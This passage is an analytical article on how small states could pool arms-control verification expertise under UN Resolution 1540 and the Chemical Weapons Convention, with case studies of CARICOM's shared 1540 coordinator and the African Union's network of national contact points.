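# Regional Pooling of Verification Expertise among Small States

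## What verification asks of a small state and why pooling could help

In regional pooling of verification expertise, several states share specialists, equipment or an institution for arms control work instead of each keeping its own. Verification means using declarations, inspections, measurements or records to check whether a state or firm does what a rule requires. This takes chemists, customs specialists, lawyers and people who know how to inspect an industrial site. A country of a few hundred thousand inhabitants rarely employs all of them, yet it owes the same reports, laws and controls as a large country. Much of the experience among small states comes from two sets of rules on weapons of mass destruction, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). A small state that hosts a large AI data center would face a more severe shortage of the same kind,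 because no worldwide body has inspectors for AI.

The shortage has an economic cause. Jahan and Wang (2013), writing for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), define small states as those with fewer than 1.5 million people and note that they cannot spread the fixed costs of government over a large population. Drafting a law on toxic chemicals takes about as much work for 100,000 people as for 100 million, but the smaller country has a thousandth of the people to pay for it. Zhu (2013), also of the IMF, finds that running costs are higher too and gives the example of Kiribati, where about 100,000 people are spread over 3.5 million square kilometers of ocean. An inspector there would spend more time traveling by boat than inspecting factories.

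### The duties in law

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) gives every state three duties. A state must not support non-state actors (people or groups acting without any state's lawful authority) who try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It must pass and enforce laws that forbid such actors to make, acquire, move or use those weapons, or to finance anyone who does. It must also keep domestic controls over the weapons and related materials. These controls cover accounting for and guarding them, policing the border, and controlling exports and trans-shipment (the transfer of cargo from one ship to another en route), with penalties for violations.

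The Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes it binding on all members, whatever their size and whether or not they have joined the relevant treaties. The resolution leaves some flexibility because it calls for "appropriate effective" measures, and a state without a chemical plant has little to account for or guard. But a state with a small population can still have a lot of trans-shipped cargo to monitor. Finlay (2009), in *Bridging the Security/Development Divide with UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, reported that more than 10 million standard container units passed through the Caribbean Basin in 2007, and several of the islands that handle them are very small.

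The resolution also called on states to send a first report within six months to a new body, the 1540 Committee. Many small states missed that deadline, including half the members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a regional organization of fifteen mostly small states. In November 2025, more than 21 years after adoption, the 1540 Committee (2025) counted 185 member states that had reported and eight that had not. But a report only describes the steps a state has taken or plans to take, and the Committee has no inspectors to check it.

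That absence goes back to the drafting. Finlay recounts that some governments insisted that the Committee should have no power to judge whether states comply. The Committee has therefore worked through persuasion and help ever since. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) newsletter *1540 in Focus* (2026) reports that Council members heard in March 2026 about 26 outreach events held since the previous August and about the Committee's first technical guide to national export controls, which is voluntary. The next full review of the resolution is due in 2027.

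The CWC has a far more extensive verification system. It bans chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague employs inspectors to check that its parties keep to the ban. The *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (World Federation of United Nations Associations, 2025) explains that states declare their relevant military and industrial sites, the OPCW assesses the declarations, and inspectors then visit the sites to check that the declarations are accurate.

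Each party must name a national authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW. According to the OPCW's *National Implementation Framework* (2019), this office gathers information from plants and traders, checks it for discrepancies before sending it to the OPCW, prepares companies to receive inspectors, and tells customs, police, industry and half a dozen ministries what the treaty requires of them. The treaty does not prescribe the office's size or structure, so it could be a department or one civil servant with other duties.

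Every party also owes seven "initial measures", even if it has no chemical plant that it would have to declare. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists them:

- legal definitions that match the treaty's;
- a control regime for toxic chemicals, with reports on imports and exports of the chemicals on the treaty's three lists, or schedules;
- a ban on the activities the treaty prohibits;
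- penalties for breaking it;
- application of the criminal law to the state's own nationals abroad;
- a legal basis for issuing regulations;
- the national authority itself.

States with declarable plants must also declare production, manage licensing, give inspectors access and protect confidential business information. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 710 OPCW inspections on Chinese territory up to March 2025. An island with no declarable plant has nothing for routine industry inspectors to visit, but it still needs a lawyer, a customs specialist and a chemist to carry out the seven measures.

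How well do small states manage? By July 2025, 192 of the 193 parties had a national authority, but only 130 had legislation covering all seven measures. Another 36 had part of it and 27 had reported none. It would be natural to blame size, and the country lists in the OPCW's overview do not really bear that out. Kiribati, Nauru and Niue have complete legislation. Within CARICOM, so do Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, while Jamaica and Haiti, by far the most populous members, have none. (The figures rest on what states themselves report, and they count laws, which is a different thing from having people to enforce them.)

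The OPCW lists several reasons for the gaps. Some governments have more pressing business, some lose momentum at each election, and some cannot get their ministries to agree. In several countries staff leave and no one has kept the files. Only "a few" report that they lack the technical expertise to draft the law. Shared experts could help with staff turnover and missing expertise, but they could do much less about a cabinet that has other priorities. Finlay thought it hardly reasonable to expect governments with neglected schools and clinics to put weapons controls first.

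### Helping a state comply and checking that it does

The OPCW's staff operate the treaty's verification regime and give technical assistance to states that ask for it. These jobs are easily confused, and the same chemist could do either. A chemist giving assistance comes by invitation, sees what the government chooses to show, and gives advice that the government may ignore. An inspector works on behalf of all the treaty's parties, has a legal right to enter, and may write a finding that the government dislikes.

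Pooling is much easier for advising than for inspecting. A group of states can share an adviser by exchanging letters. To share an inspector, they need a law in each country that lets a foreign official enter the sites, and some agreement on who sees the results. Combining the two roles is also awkward, since someone who drafted a state's declaration is badly placed to judge it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention assumes that a state checks the firms on its own territory, and Security Council Resolution 1540 in effect requires it. A regional pool can supply expertise for these checks while the state keeps the legal authority. A national official holds the warrant and asks the questions, and an accompanying specialist from the pool explains what the equipment is for. This may be the most useful arrangement for a small state because it needs no new international authority.

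### Five forms of pooling

States have several ways to share expertise, and they differ mainly in how much authority leaves the national capital.

The lightest form of pooling is a regional coordinator, an official who helps a group of states carry out a shared obligation. The states share the coordinator's time, contacts, model laws and report templates. Everything with legal effect stays national: the legislation, the reports, the border controls and the point of contact (the official each state names to deal with the 1540 Committee).

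States that train their officials together can share teachers and course material. In July 2019 CARICOM's coordinator for Resolution 1540 asked the 1540 Committee for a course, and two months later officials from nine Caribbean governments spent three days in Bridgetown, Barbados, with specialists from the OPCW, the World Customs Organization and other bodies. The Committee's *Information Note* (2019) records that they practised drafting action plans and requests for assistance, and that Canada paid. None of the nine governments could sensibly have brought in those specialists on its own. But only the officials who attended gained the expertise, and a government loses it when they leave.

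A roster is a list of trained specialists who keep their national jobs but can be lent to other states for a week or two at a time. Each specialist's home state pays their salary and decides whether to release them. The release decision is the weak point, because a customs service with one expert on chemical cargo may not want to lend that expert in a busy month. A visiting specialist also has no powers of entry unless the receiving state's law grants them.

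States that use a common laboratory share its instruments, its analysts and the expense of proving that its results are reliable. Each government still takes its own samples, keeps them secure in transit and decides how to respond to the results. But it gives up some authority, because once it has agreed to accept the laboratory's findings as evidence, it cannot easily dismiss one that embarrasses it.

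A joint inspectorate is the most extensive of the five arrangements and the rarest. It is a standing body whose staff may inspect facilities in all the member states, so the members share the right of entry as well as the inspectors. Each state normally still handles its own prosecutions and penalties, but governments give up more control than under the other four arrangements.

### The arithmetic of shared staff

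A hypothetical example shows why pooling attracts small states. Suppose verification needs five specialisms and each of eight states has one facility to check. Each facility takes 40 specialist-days a year, spread evenly over the specialisms, and a specialist works 200 days a year. Acting alone, each state employs one person per specialism, while a pool employs two per specialism for the whole region.

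| | Eight states acting alone | One pool for eight states |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists employed | 40 | 10 |
| Working days available | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Working days needed | 320 | 320 |
| Share of time used | 4% | 16% |
| Days of practice per specialist per year | 8 | 32 |
| Chance of losing at least one skill in a year | 67% (for each state) | 18% (for the whole pool) |

The pool does the same work with a quarter of the staff. The extra practice each inspector gets may matter as much as the saving, because someone who inspects for eight days a year will have trouble staying good at it. No small state actually keeps five idle specialists. It gives the job to an official with other duties or goes without, so the alternative to a pool is often very little expertise.

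The last row covers staff losses, assuming each specialist has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year. A state with one person per specialism keeps all five skills only if all five people stay. The probability of that is 0.8^5, or 33%, so the state has a 67% chance of losing at least one skill. The pool loses a skill only if both people in a specialism leave, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Its chance of losing at least one skill is therefore 1 − 0.96^5, or 18%.

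This assumes that departures are independent, and they may well not be. Two chemists on the same donor-funded contract, for example, leave together when the money stops. If both members of every pair always left together, the pool's risk would return to 67%. Losses in a pool also affect every member. If the pool loses both of its chemists, all eight states are without chemistry expertise at once, whereas a state acting alone that loses its chemist might borrow one from the seven neighbors that still have theirs. On average the pool still does much better, with 1.6 missing skills a year summed over the eight states, compared with 8 when each state acts alone.

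### Costs that the arithmetic omits

The example leaves out travel, but the pool would still have time to spare if it were included. If every day of work in another country required another day of travel, the pool would use 32% of its time instead of 16%. Paying for flights could still be a problem, and one travel day per working day is optimistic in an ocean region like Kiribati's.

Simultaneous demands are harder to absorb, so a shared team has to be large enough for years when many requests arrive together. An average of 16% does not show whether three states will need a chemist in the same week when the pool has only two. The Eastern Caribbean Central Bank, which supervises banks for a group of small island economies, has faced something similar. Its governor told GlobalCapital's *Central Bank Governor of the Year, Caribbean* that several banks were in trouble when he took office, and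 that the central bank raised its supervision staff from 20 to 30.

Differing laws complicate the work of a pool's lawyers more than that of its chemists, because a lawyer serving eight countries has to know eight statutes and eight sets of rules on evidence. But a specialist in financial regulation, quoted in the Commonwealth Scholarship Commission's *Delivering stronger financial regulation in the Caribbean*, found that working across eight countries also made it possible to see which rules worked best in one and recommend them to the others.

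Then there is the cost of agreeing, on which economists have done the most careful work. Andriamananjara and Schiff (2001), in *Regional Cooperation among Microstates*, asked when very small countries should negotiate with the outside world as a group. Schiff (2010), in *Small State Regional Cooperation, South-South and South-North Migration, and International Trade*, later extended the model. For a group of n states, the benefit to each member on each issue is

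B(n) = R(n) − C_I(n) − C_R(n)

where R is what the group's bargaining power brings in, C_I is each member's share of the cost of dealing with outsiders, and C_R is the cost of reaching a common position within the group. In Schiff's example the shared cost is simply x/n, where x is what a state would pay alone. The second member to join therefore saves each state half of x. The eighth saves each state only x/7 − x/8, or less than 2% of x. Meanwhile C_R rises faster and faster as members join, and faster still if they are unlike one another. At some point the next member costs more in meetings than it saves in shared expense, and the group should stop growing.

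Two further results carry over to verification fairly well. The best group size rises with the number of issues, partly because states that already cooperate find each additional agreement easier. This favors a pool that serves Resolution 1540, the CWC and perhaps other obligations over one built for a single treaty. When existing members can charge newcomers a fee, they admit more of them, until the group reaches the size that is best for the whole region. The term R fits less well, because an inspection team does not bargain, except perhaps with a foreign company much larger than the member states' economies.

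The evidence for the model illustrates it more than tests it. *Regional groupings among microstates*, a working paper that makes the same argument, describes how CARICOM's members pooled their negotiators and took common positions in trade talks, which won them a hearing that none could have had alone. But negotiators do not inspect a member's factories, and public services offer closer precedents. Favaro (2008), in *Small States, Smart Solutions*, a World Bank volume of case studies, looked at small states that had outsourced government functions to make them cheaper and better, including justice, banking supervision and the regulation of public utilities. A bank supervisor reads a firm's private records and may report that it has broken the rules, which is close to what an arms control inspector does. So small states have been willing to hand this sort of work to a shared body, at least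 in finance.

Small states that pool a public service come to depend on the regional body that provides it. Favaro (2011), in *Using Regional Institutions to Improve the Quality of Public Services*, gives three reasons why buying a service this way differs from importing goods. Countries cannot shop for security or justice in a market. The provider operates at arm's length from its client governments and may act against their interests. Changing providers is also much harder than changing suppliers of ordinary goods. All three reasons would apply to verification. A government unhappy with its regional inspectors would have nobody else to hire, and would probably have let its own specialists go years earlier.

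The usual protection is for each state to keep at least one official at home who is competent to read and challenge the pool's reports. In the worked example, that adds eight posts and raises the total from 10 to 18, still fewer than half of the 40 the states would need alone. Those eight officials would be busy, because international links bring their own meetings, country papers and questionnaires, as the Commonwealth Secretariat observed of education ministries in small states. Of the 27 CWC parties with no reported legislation, only nine answered the OPCW's 2025 request for an update.

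## The Caribbean's shared coordinator for Resolution 1540

CARICOM appears to have been the first regional organization to employ a full-time coordinator for Resolution 1540. O'Neil Hamilton, a Jamaican diplomat, took the job in 2009 and worked for all fourteen CARICOM members that belong to the UN (every member except Montserrat, a British territory). He could advise and persuade but had no power to inspect or enforce. Most accounts of the program praise it, but most come from people who ran, designed or funded it. The UN's dated lists of national reports are a better test, and they suggest that the coordinator had much less effect on reporting than supporters believed.

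### From cricket security to a shared post

The Caribbean hosted the Cricket World Cup in 2007, and no host country could have met the security requirements alone. Stabroek News' *CARICOM states moving together to implement WMD non-proliferation* (2011), which carries a release from CARICOM's secretariat, reports that after two assessments of the terrorist threat, heads of government adopted a regional security plan in February 2007 and pooled police and soldiers. In June 2008, CARICOM's ambassadors at the UN recommended that members also implement Resolution 1540 together, because a shortage of legal, regulatory and administrative capacity was hindering their individual efforts.

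The second pool was far smaller than the first, with members sharing one official. The tournament had a fixed date, and any government could picture a bomb in a stadium, whereas Resolution 1540 dealt with a danger that felt remote, and its reporting deadline had passed years before.

Sources disagree about when the program began. A cable from the US Embassy in Kingston (2009) describes Hamilton as "newly-installed" at a workshop there in mid-June 2009, where he introduced himself to 12 governments. CARICOM's *United Nations Security Council (UNSC) Resolution 1540* puts the formal start in January 2010. Both dates can be right if Hamilton started work some months before the official launch.

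The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, had done the preparatory work. *Beyond Boundaries* (2013), published by Carnegie Corporation of New York, which helped fund Stimson's work, describes meetings with Caribbean officials in Santo Domingo and Kingston. The organizers asked about gun trafficking and economic development, not weapons of mass destruction. In Kingston, a UN expert then explained that money intended for weapons controls could meet some of the needs the officials had described. CARICOM later sent the 1540 Committee a formal request for help on behalf of the whole region. The *Report of the Committee established pursuant to Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2011) records only one other regional organization, from Central America, that made such a request in the three years to April 2011.

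### The dual-benefit argument

The reasoning behind those meetings is that the same border controls can help stop weapons of mass destruction as well as guns and drugs. Finlay (2014) calls this a "dual-benefit" model in *Southern Flows*, a book of regional case studies. Finlay puts the world's military spending at more than $1.1 trillion and its development assistance at about $106 billion, so a poor country has access to much more money if it can draw on donors' security budgets. The donor pays for port security or customs training to stop a weapons shipment. The receiving government accepts because it wants to catch smugglers, and it has a reason to maintain the equipment after the donor leaves because it uses it every day.

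Hamilton's chapter in Finlay's book covers the Caribbean. The scanners and surveillance procedures that find drugs and small arms can also find weapons materials. The methods for tracing laundered money are much like those for tracing a weapons network's finances. First responders do many of the same things after a chemical attack as after an accidental spill, and a clinic network that spots natural disease outbreaks will also spot deliberate ones. The everyday threats were serious enough to make the offer attractive. The book cites UN estimates of 21 murders a year per 100,000 people in the Caribbean and of cocaine money worth 2.3% of the region's GDP.

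He also argued that passing a control law might bring in investment, because countries that produce sensitive technology often forbid their firms to sell it to buyers in countries without export controls. But Caribbean companies mostly believed that checks on buyers would get in the way of trade.

The argument is persuasive for equipment but less so for skills. A customs officer can recognize a pistol on sight, but a drum of industrial chemicals has lawful uses, so the officer has to work out what it contains, whether a rule controls it and who the buyer is. The overlap is smaller still for legislation, since prosecuting a cocaine smuggler does not require a licensing law for dual-use goods (civilian goods that can also help to make weapons). A government that accepted the program only for its side benefits would take the training and equipment and put off the law.

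The argument also failed to fully persuade the governments. In 2019, ten years into the program, Hamilton told a workshop of Caribbean parliamentarians that one of its main challenges was still making chemical, biological and nuclear threats seem important beside guns, drugs and gangs. Parliamentarians for Global Action published his presentation as *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention*. The donors had not fully adopted the model either. Hamilton noted in his 2014 chapter that they had not yet followed Stimson's proposal to combine their security and development money.

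### What the coordinator did

The coordinator helped governments with their reports to the 1540 Committee and encouraged them to write national action plans. He also organized legal work, training and a common list of controlled goods. He seems to have spent much of his time connecting outside specialists with the officials who needed them.

The legal work began with gap analyses, which compare each requirement of the resolution with a country's existing laws to find what is missing. According to Hamilton's chapter, the US State Department funded the legislative effort, and members did the analyses with non-governmental organizations, which were also developing a reference law on trade in sensitive goods. CARICOM adds that the University of Georgia's Center for International Trade and Security provided technical help through the 1540 Committee. Hamilton told Carnegie Corporation of New York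 that the states were similar enough to adopt the same model legislation. One group of lawyers could then draft it for all fourteen.

UNLIREC, the UN's disarmament center for Latin America and the Caribbean, studied Grenada's laws with State Department funding and presented its conclusions in June 2014 (UNLIREC 2014). Hamilton and an expert from the 1540 Committee joined the attorney general's office and the foreign ministry for the first meeting. Officials from almost 15 national institutions then spent two days going through the findings. Grenada still needed specific law on transporting, transferring and trans-shipping weapons materials, as well as lists of the goods to control. The participants drew up a tentative work plan that included a visit by South African officials to help with the drafting. Even with this outside help, Grenada's own lawyers and parliament still had to act.

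Training for customs officers started in July 2010 with what CARICOM calls the first commodity identification course held in the Caribbean. The US National Nuclear Security Administration and the St. Augustine campus of the University of the West Indies ran it with the program. Commodity identification means recognizing sensitive goods in a shipment. According to Hamilton's chapter, simplified materials group the goods by appearance rather than by function, and use markings, packaging, size, weight and price as clues. This suits officers inspecting a container, who can see that a box is too heavy or too expensive for its label but cannot test the alloy in a valve. CARICOM also arranged sessions with the World Customs Organization on identifying risky shipments, and with the OPCW on chemicals.

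Officers also need to know which goods the rules cover. A control list names the items that traders need a license to ship, and large exporting countries' lists are long and technical. Wilton Park's *Strengthening strategic trade controls in the Caribbean* describes a conference that set out to draw up a common list and a licensing framework for CARICOM members. The Caribbean Control List spares each country from having to classify thousands of products itself, but Hamilton acknowledged in 2019 that it creates no prohibition or regulation in any member state. An officer who finds a listed item can therefore hold it only if a national law allows it. Hamilton credited the list with a "measurable impact" but did not provide a measurement.

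Regional training suited some officials better than others. The 1540 Committee's *Training Course for 1540 Points of Contact* (2019), on the Barbados course that Hamilton had requested, records that the contact officials found regional training useful and wanted more of it. At a seminar in Belize, participants asked for customs training at the national level instead, according to the Committee's *Summary Report UNLIREC Caribbean seminar on 1540 and focus lists Belize City* (2019). The difference makes sense because a country can fly its one or two contact officials to Bridgetown, but its customs officers work shifts at several ports and have to be trained there.

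Hamilton also tried to make each piece of work count toward several obligations. In his 2019 presentation, he explained that a country's laws implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, or biological and nuclear treaties, can also meet part of Resolution 1540. From 2017 he sat on a regional health security body for the same reason.

The coordinator may have been most useful as a go-between, although nobody has measured this. UNLIREC describes a two-day workshop attended by four CARICOM governments and at least ten outside bodies, including an American national laboratory, a law firm, the International Maritime Organization and the Stimson Center. If fourteen governments each dealt separately with ten outside bodies, they would have 140 relationships to maintain, compared with 24 if they all worked through one official. Finlay says that in many of these governments a single person handles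 weapons issues along with a dozen or more other subjects, and that donors who do not coordinate wear that person out.

### Reports before and after

The program's supporters say it transformed reporting to the 1540 Committee. According to an editor's note in *Southern Flows*, two years after the resolution was adopted, no CARICOM member had reported. Carnegie Corporation of New York repeats a remark that "zero percent" of the Caribbean countries had done so. Finlay attributes the remark to the Committee's chairman at the time. In his chapter, Hamilton credits outside support, including the money for his post, with prompting members to report.

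The starting point in this story is wrong. *Report of the Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)* (2006) lists six CARICOM members that had reported by April 2006: the Bahamas, Belize, Grenada, Guyana, Jamaica, and Trinidad and Tobago. Hamilton's figure for 2006 is two, but he counted only reports he considered adequate. The 1540 Committee's 2011 report dates every first report, so it shows what had changed before Hamilton arrived. It also allows a comparison with the twelve Pacific island states in the UN, which are similarly small and scattered and had no such coordinator while their reports were coming in.

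| First reports received by | CARICOM (14 states) | Pacific islands (12 states) |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2004, the deadline | 2 | 0 |
| April 2006 | 6 | 4 |
| End of June 2008 | 11 | 11 |
| Mid-June 2009, Hamilton newly in post | 12 | 11 |
| 24 April 2011 | 13 | 11 |

Twelve of the fourteen had reported before Hamilton introduced himself in Kingston. Saint Lucia followed in December 2009, and Haiti still had not reported by April 2011. The big increase came between April 2006 and June 2008, when seven Pacific states sent a first report, compared with five in the Caribbean.

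A more likely cause is pressure from the 1540 Committee. In 2006 the Committee noted that 55 of the 62 states that had not submitted a report were in Africa, the Caribbean and the South Pacific, and it recommended concentrating on regions with specific needs. It later asked governments for a first report or for more information, and by 27 April 2008 it had heard from over 150 states. Nine countries in those three regions, including Barbados, Dominica, Nauru and Palau, sent their first reports in the four weeks before the Security Council renewed the Committee's mandate on 25 April 2008. Stimson's meetings may have helped with the Caribbean reports, but they cannot explain the Pacific ones.

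Slow publication may have added to the confusion. The Permanent Mission of Saint Kitts and Nevis' *Note verbale dated 30 June 2008* (2009) and the Permanent Mission of Dominica's *Note verbale dated 2008/04/17* (2009) both became public only in March 2009. Readers of the published documents would have seen these reports appear shortly before the new coordinator did. Dominica's report fills a document of only four pages, so a first report can be very short.

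This comparison is rough and covers only first reports, but the coordinator was also supposed to help members update theirs. There is little sign of that in the early years. Between its 2008 report and April 2011, the Committee received additional information from 16 states that had already reported, none of them in CARICOM. Over the next six months, it named only Croatia, Peru and Qatar as having sent more, though it said that many others had passed on information in meetings. The records from 2020 are mixed. In December the 1540 Committee (2020) still listed only a 2006 report for Antigua and Barbuda, but its file on Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had gained a second report in April 2020.

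The Committee's matrices are not clearly a better measure of the coordinator's effect. A matrix is a form on which the Committee's experts mark, field by field, which measures a state has in place. The worldwide average rose from 93 measures in 2008 to 128 in 2011, so a Caribbean state could have improved by more than a third in the coordinator's first years while only keeping pace with the worldwide average. The experts also use public sources to fill in matrices, even for countries that have never reported, so some of the increase may come from better searching. A marked field does not necessarily mean that the state fully meets the obligation.

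### Laws on the books

Resolution 1540 requires states to have laws, but in the 2019 presentation Hamilton, the coordinator, named only Jamaica and Grenada as having relevant legislation. Jamaica had passed a nuclear safety act in June 2015. Grenada's law dealt mainly with the domestic controls that the resolution requires, but set up no regulatory system to enforce them. Trinidad and Tobago, which has a large petrochemical industry, had no legal framework that directly addressed the misuse of dual-use goods. This was the most worrying gap, because a petrochemical economy handles far more material of concern than one based on tourism.

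After ten years, the program had two members out of fourteen to show for its work, and the laws in both were incomplete. A less demanding standard would produce a higher count. The 1540 Committee estimated in 2011 that at least 140 states worldwide had adopted some legislative measure against proliferation, but a single clause in a terrorism act can be enough to qualify.

By 2025, four CARICOM members, not including Jamaica, had all the chemical weapons legislation that the OPCW looks for, which is more progress than Hamilton's remarks suggest. The two counts measure different things, since Jamaica's act concerns nuclear safety. The OPCW's list covers only chemical weapons law, so it does not show whether a country controls exports of nuclear and biological goods. The coordinator may have contributed to some of the four countries' laws, because the program included linking the chemical treaty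 to Resolution 1540, but the OPCW also helps governments with drafting.

The slow progress on laws is consistent with the weakness in the dual-benefit argument, because legislation had the fewest side benefits of any part of the program. It would also fit the simpler explanation that cabinets and parliaments had other priorities and a coordinator has no vote in either.

### Reports without much behind them

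Hamilton's view became harsher over the years. In the 2014 book he wrote that the prospects for sustained work against proliferation were stronger than ever. In his 2024 essay *Beyond Performative Non-Proliferation*, he argues that compliance in developing countries has often become "a largely performative exercise". Governments make firm statements, name a contact official and send reports, but lack the laws and controls needed to support them. He thinks this is understandable and perhaps inevitable where health, education and food supply compete for the same money. He also says that more frequent reports have not necessarily produced fuller matrices.

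The essay covers Africa, Asia and Latin America as well as the Caribbean, so its conclusions are not about the CARICOM program alone. Still, Hamilton had strong reason to defend reporting as an achievement, so his doubts about it are more credible than his earlier praise.

He puts much of the blame on staff turnover. The officials he met were motivated but overloaded, often with reports due under several weapons treaties at once. When they leave, the country loses their training, its long-term plans stall, and it gets less out of its partnerships with donors.

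Hamilton wants each country to have its own central authority for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters, and gives Jamaica's Hazardous Substances Regulatory Authority and a similar body in Botswana as examples. Such an office would issue licenses, inspect facilities, maintain inventories and keep its records when staff leave. His focus on national institutions is notable because he spent about a decade in a regional post. A regional coordinator can do little for a government that has no permanent staff to work with. But a very small state may struggle to staff such an authority, which is the same shortage that pooling was meant to relieve.

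### Money and the future of the post

The program was cheap. Canada gave it over CDN$1.1 million between 2015 and 2019, or about CDN$275,000 a year. That is roughly CDN$20,000 a year for each of the fourteen states, which would hardly pay for a specialist in each capital. The United States funded the coordinator in the early years, and according to Carnegie Corporation of New York, the money came through the Department of Energy.

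The program cost little, but it depended on donors. In his 2014 chapter, Hamilton wrote that without the international community, work on the resolution in the Caribbean would be "negligible or nonexistent". The program also relied heavily on Hamilton himself. Members had trusted him with the job because he had led the cricket security operation, and they would not automatically trust a successor in the same way.

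From 2021 to 2023, Hamilton ran a program on Resolution 1540 for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, covering countries in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. The Centre for Biosecurity Studies' *Mr. O'Neil Hamilton*, a profile on a University of the West Indies site, describes him as the "immediate former" coordinator for CARICOM. It is unclear whether CARICOM filled the post again.

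## The African Union's network of contact points for Resolution 1540

In 2011 the African Union (AU) gave the role of coordinator for Resolution 1540 to Tarek Sharif, who already headed the defense and security division of the AU Commission, the organization's secretariat in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. CARICOM, by contrast, had hired a coordinator. One busy official could do little alone for more than fifty governments, so the arrangement relied on points of contact in national capitals, sub-regional communities such as the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), the UN Regional Centre for Peace and Disarmament in Africa (UNREC), and the Institute for Security Studies, a research organization in Pretoria. The network has kept officials meeting for more than a decade, and the 1540 Committee has recorded more African laws and controls over that time. There is much less evidence that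 states received the help they asked for.

Authorities in several African countries at first saw the resolution as interference by the Security Council and a drain on scarce staff and money, according to Arms Control Law's *Non-proliferation assistance* (2016), a blog post about a seminar in Addis Ababa. They became more receptive once donors began paying for programs that were also useful at home.

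In November 2012, 36 African states took part in a workshop in Pretoria. Its main result came two months later, when the African Union's Assembly of heads of state, in a published decision, welcomed the workshop and asked the Commission to promote Resolution 1540 across the continent. This gave Sharif's office a mandate from the governments it was supposed to advise.

### From a named contact to a trained one

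To arrange help for a country, donors, regional organizations and the 1540 Committee start with its point of contact. UNODA's *Strengthening the African Network of National Points of Contact* (2024) explains that each state decides what the job involves. The arrangements therefore vary a good deal. When three countries described theirs at a course in 2024, Angola's speaker ran a national arms control authority, Cameroon's worked in the presidency and Nigeria's worked in the national security adviser's office. Mozambique's contact was a military adviser at its UN mission in New York.

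A participant at the Addis Ababa seminar pointed out that a very senior contact is hard to reach and a junior one has little influence at home. In *Opening remarks* to the same 2024 course, De La Gasca (2024) counted 42 African states with a point of contact, five of which had named their first within the past year. The other 12 still had none, 13 years after the AU took up the work.

In 2014 the AU paid for a workshop with UNREC that taught points of contact to draft action plans, develop laws and write national reports, according to the 1540 Committee. The Committee brought its own series of courses to Africa in August 2018, with a course in Addis Ababa for French-speaking countries. The United Nations' *Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) Point of Contact Training* records that AU member states helped pay for it. The European Union funded a course for English-speaking countries in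 the same city in March 2019, the United Nations announced. It is unclear what either course changed in the countries that sent officials.

The next course was held more than five years later, in November 2024, with funding from South Korea and the United States. Officials from 42 states attended. The 1540 Committee arranged private meetings between its chair and individual delegations, where it could press for overdue reports and hear requests for help. States that had never reported promised to do so. In a survey at the end of the three-day course, 93% of participants said it had made their role completely or considerably clear, but this is little evidence of what they managed to do at home.

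The Institute for Security Studies' *Helping African states to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction* announced an earlier workshop, two days of practical training in Pretoria in April 2014 to help seven governments meet the resolution's requirements, including the national report. Sixteen months later, *Implementation of the Resolution UNSCR 1540 (2004) in Africa* (Prenat, 2015) listed the 18 UN members that had still not sent a first report. Fourteen were African, and five of those were among the seven the workshop was meant to help: the Gambia, Somalia, Swaziland (now Eswatini), Zambia and Zimbabwe. A lack of drafting skills was evidently not the only obstacle to reporting.

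By November 2025, only eight states worldwide had still not reported, so at least six of the fourteen African governments must have done so in the meantime. The training may have helped, but the Committee was also writing to these governments directly, most recently in September 2025.

### Togo's action plan

A trained contact can help the government draft a national action plan, a voluntary document that sets out what the state will do and where it needs help. Togo, in West Africa, had about seven million people in 2015, well above the IMF's threshold for a small state, but it had the same shortage of specialists as small states.

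On 22 April 2015 Togo's foreign ministry asked the 1540 Committee to help it write a plan. The Committee agreed within three weeks, and in mid-June two of its experts spent two days in Lomé, the capital, with UNREC and officials from about fifteen government bodies. The 1540 Committee lists the prime minister's office, the military, the financial intelligence unit and several ministries among them, along with staff from the University of Lomé. They worked through the Committee's matrix for Togo and turned the gaps into tasks. (A sentence in the Committee's note on the visit refers to Malawi where it should refer to Togo. It looks like a leftover from another country's visit, which suggests that the exercise was fairly standardized.)

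Togo sent the finished plan to the Committee on 6 July, eleven weeks after asking for help. That is fast for a government short of experts, but Togo was better placed than most because UNREC has its headquarters in Lomé.

The Government of Togo's *National Action Plan for the Implementation of Resolution 1540 (2004) in Togo* (2015) admits that the country had no national authority for the chemical, nuclear or biological treaties, and that members of the commission responsible for the resolution lacked expertise. The government's much shorter first report had described implementation as "effective" thanks to the daily work of the police and gendarmerie, and had mentioned a draft law on chemical weapons. The 2015 plan still listed the law to create a chemical weapons authority as a task to be done.

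The plan has ten activities, spread over 2016 to 2022. Some of the main tasks were:

| Task | Planned for | Outside partners include |
|---|---|---|
| Create national authorities for the three kinds of weapons | 2016–2018 | OPCW |
| Hold a national workshop on controlling strategic goods | First half of 2017 | OPCW, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Train instructors in border control | Second half of 2017 | 1540 Committee, World Customs Organization |
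| Train army officers to identify dangerous goods | 2018 | 1540 Committee, OPCW, IAEA |
| Buy and maintain equipment | 2017–2022 | World Customs Organization, OPCW, IAEA |

The plan lists both the national budget and outside partners as funding sources for almost every task. It gives no amounts, so a donor could see what Togo wanted but not what it would cost. The plan also has no measures of success, so a workshop would count as done if the right people attended, whether or not customs officers then stopped any illicit goods.

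In Togo, much of the work fell to the point of contact, who shared responsibility for most of the training and for relations with companies and civil society, and was solely responsible for updating the Committee. An official with that workload needs deputies more than further training. Togo was one of only three governments that had submitted plans by August 2015, along with Niger and Senegal. Ghana, Lesotho and Malawi had done so by the end of 2016.

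### Finding a donor

The 1540 Committee does not have the resources to provide the help that states request. Prenat, who was one of its experts, described it as a clearinghouse that receives each request, circulates it and tries to match it with a government or organization that can offer money or specialists. Up to nine experts support this work for the whole world.

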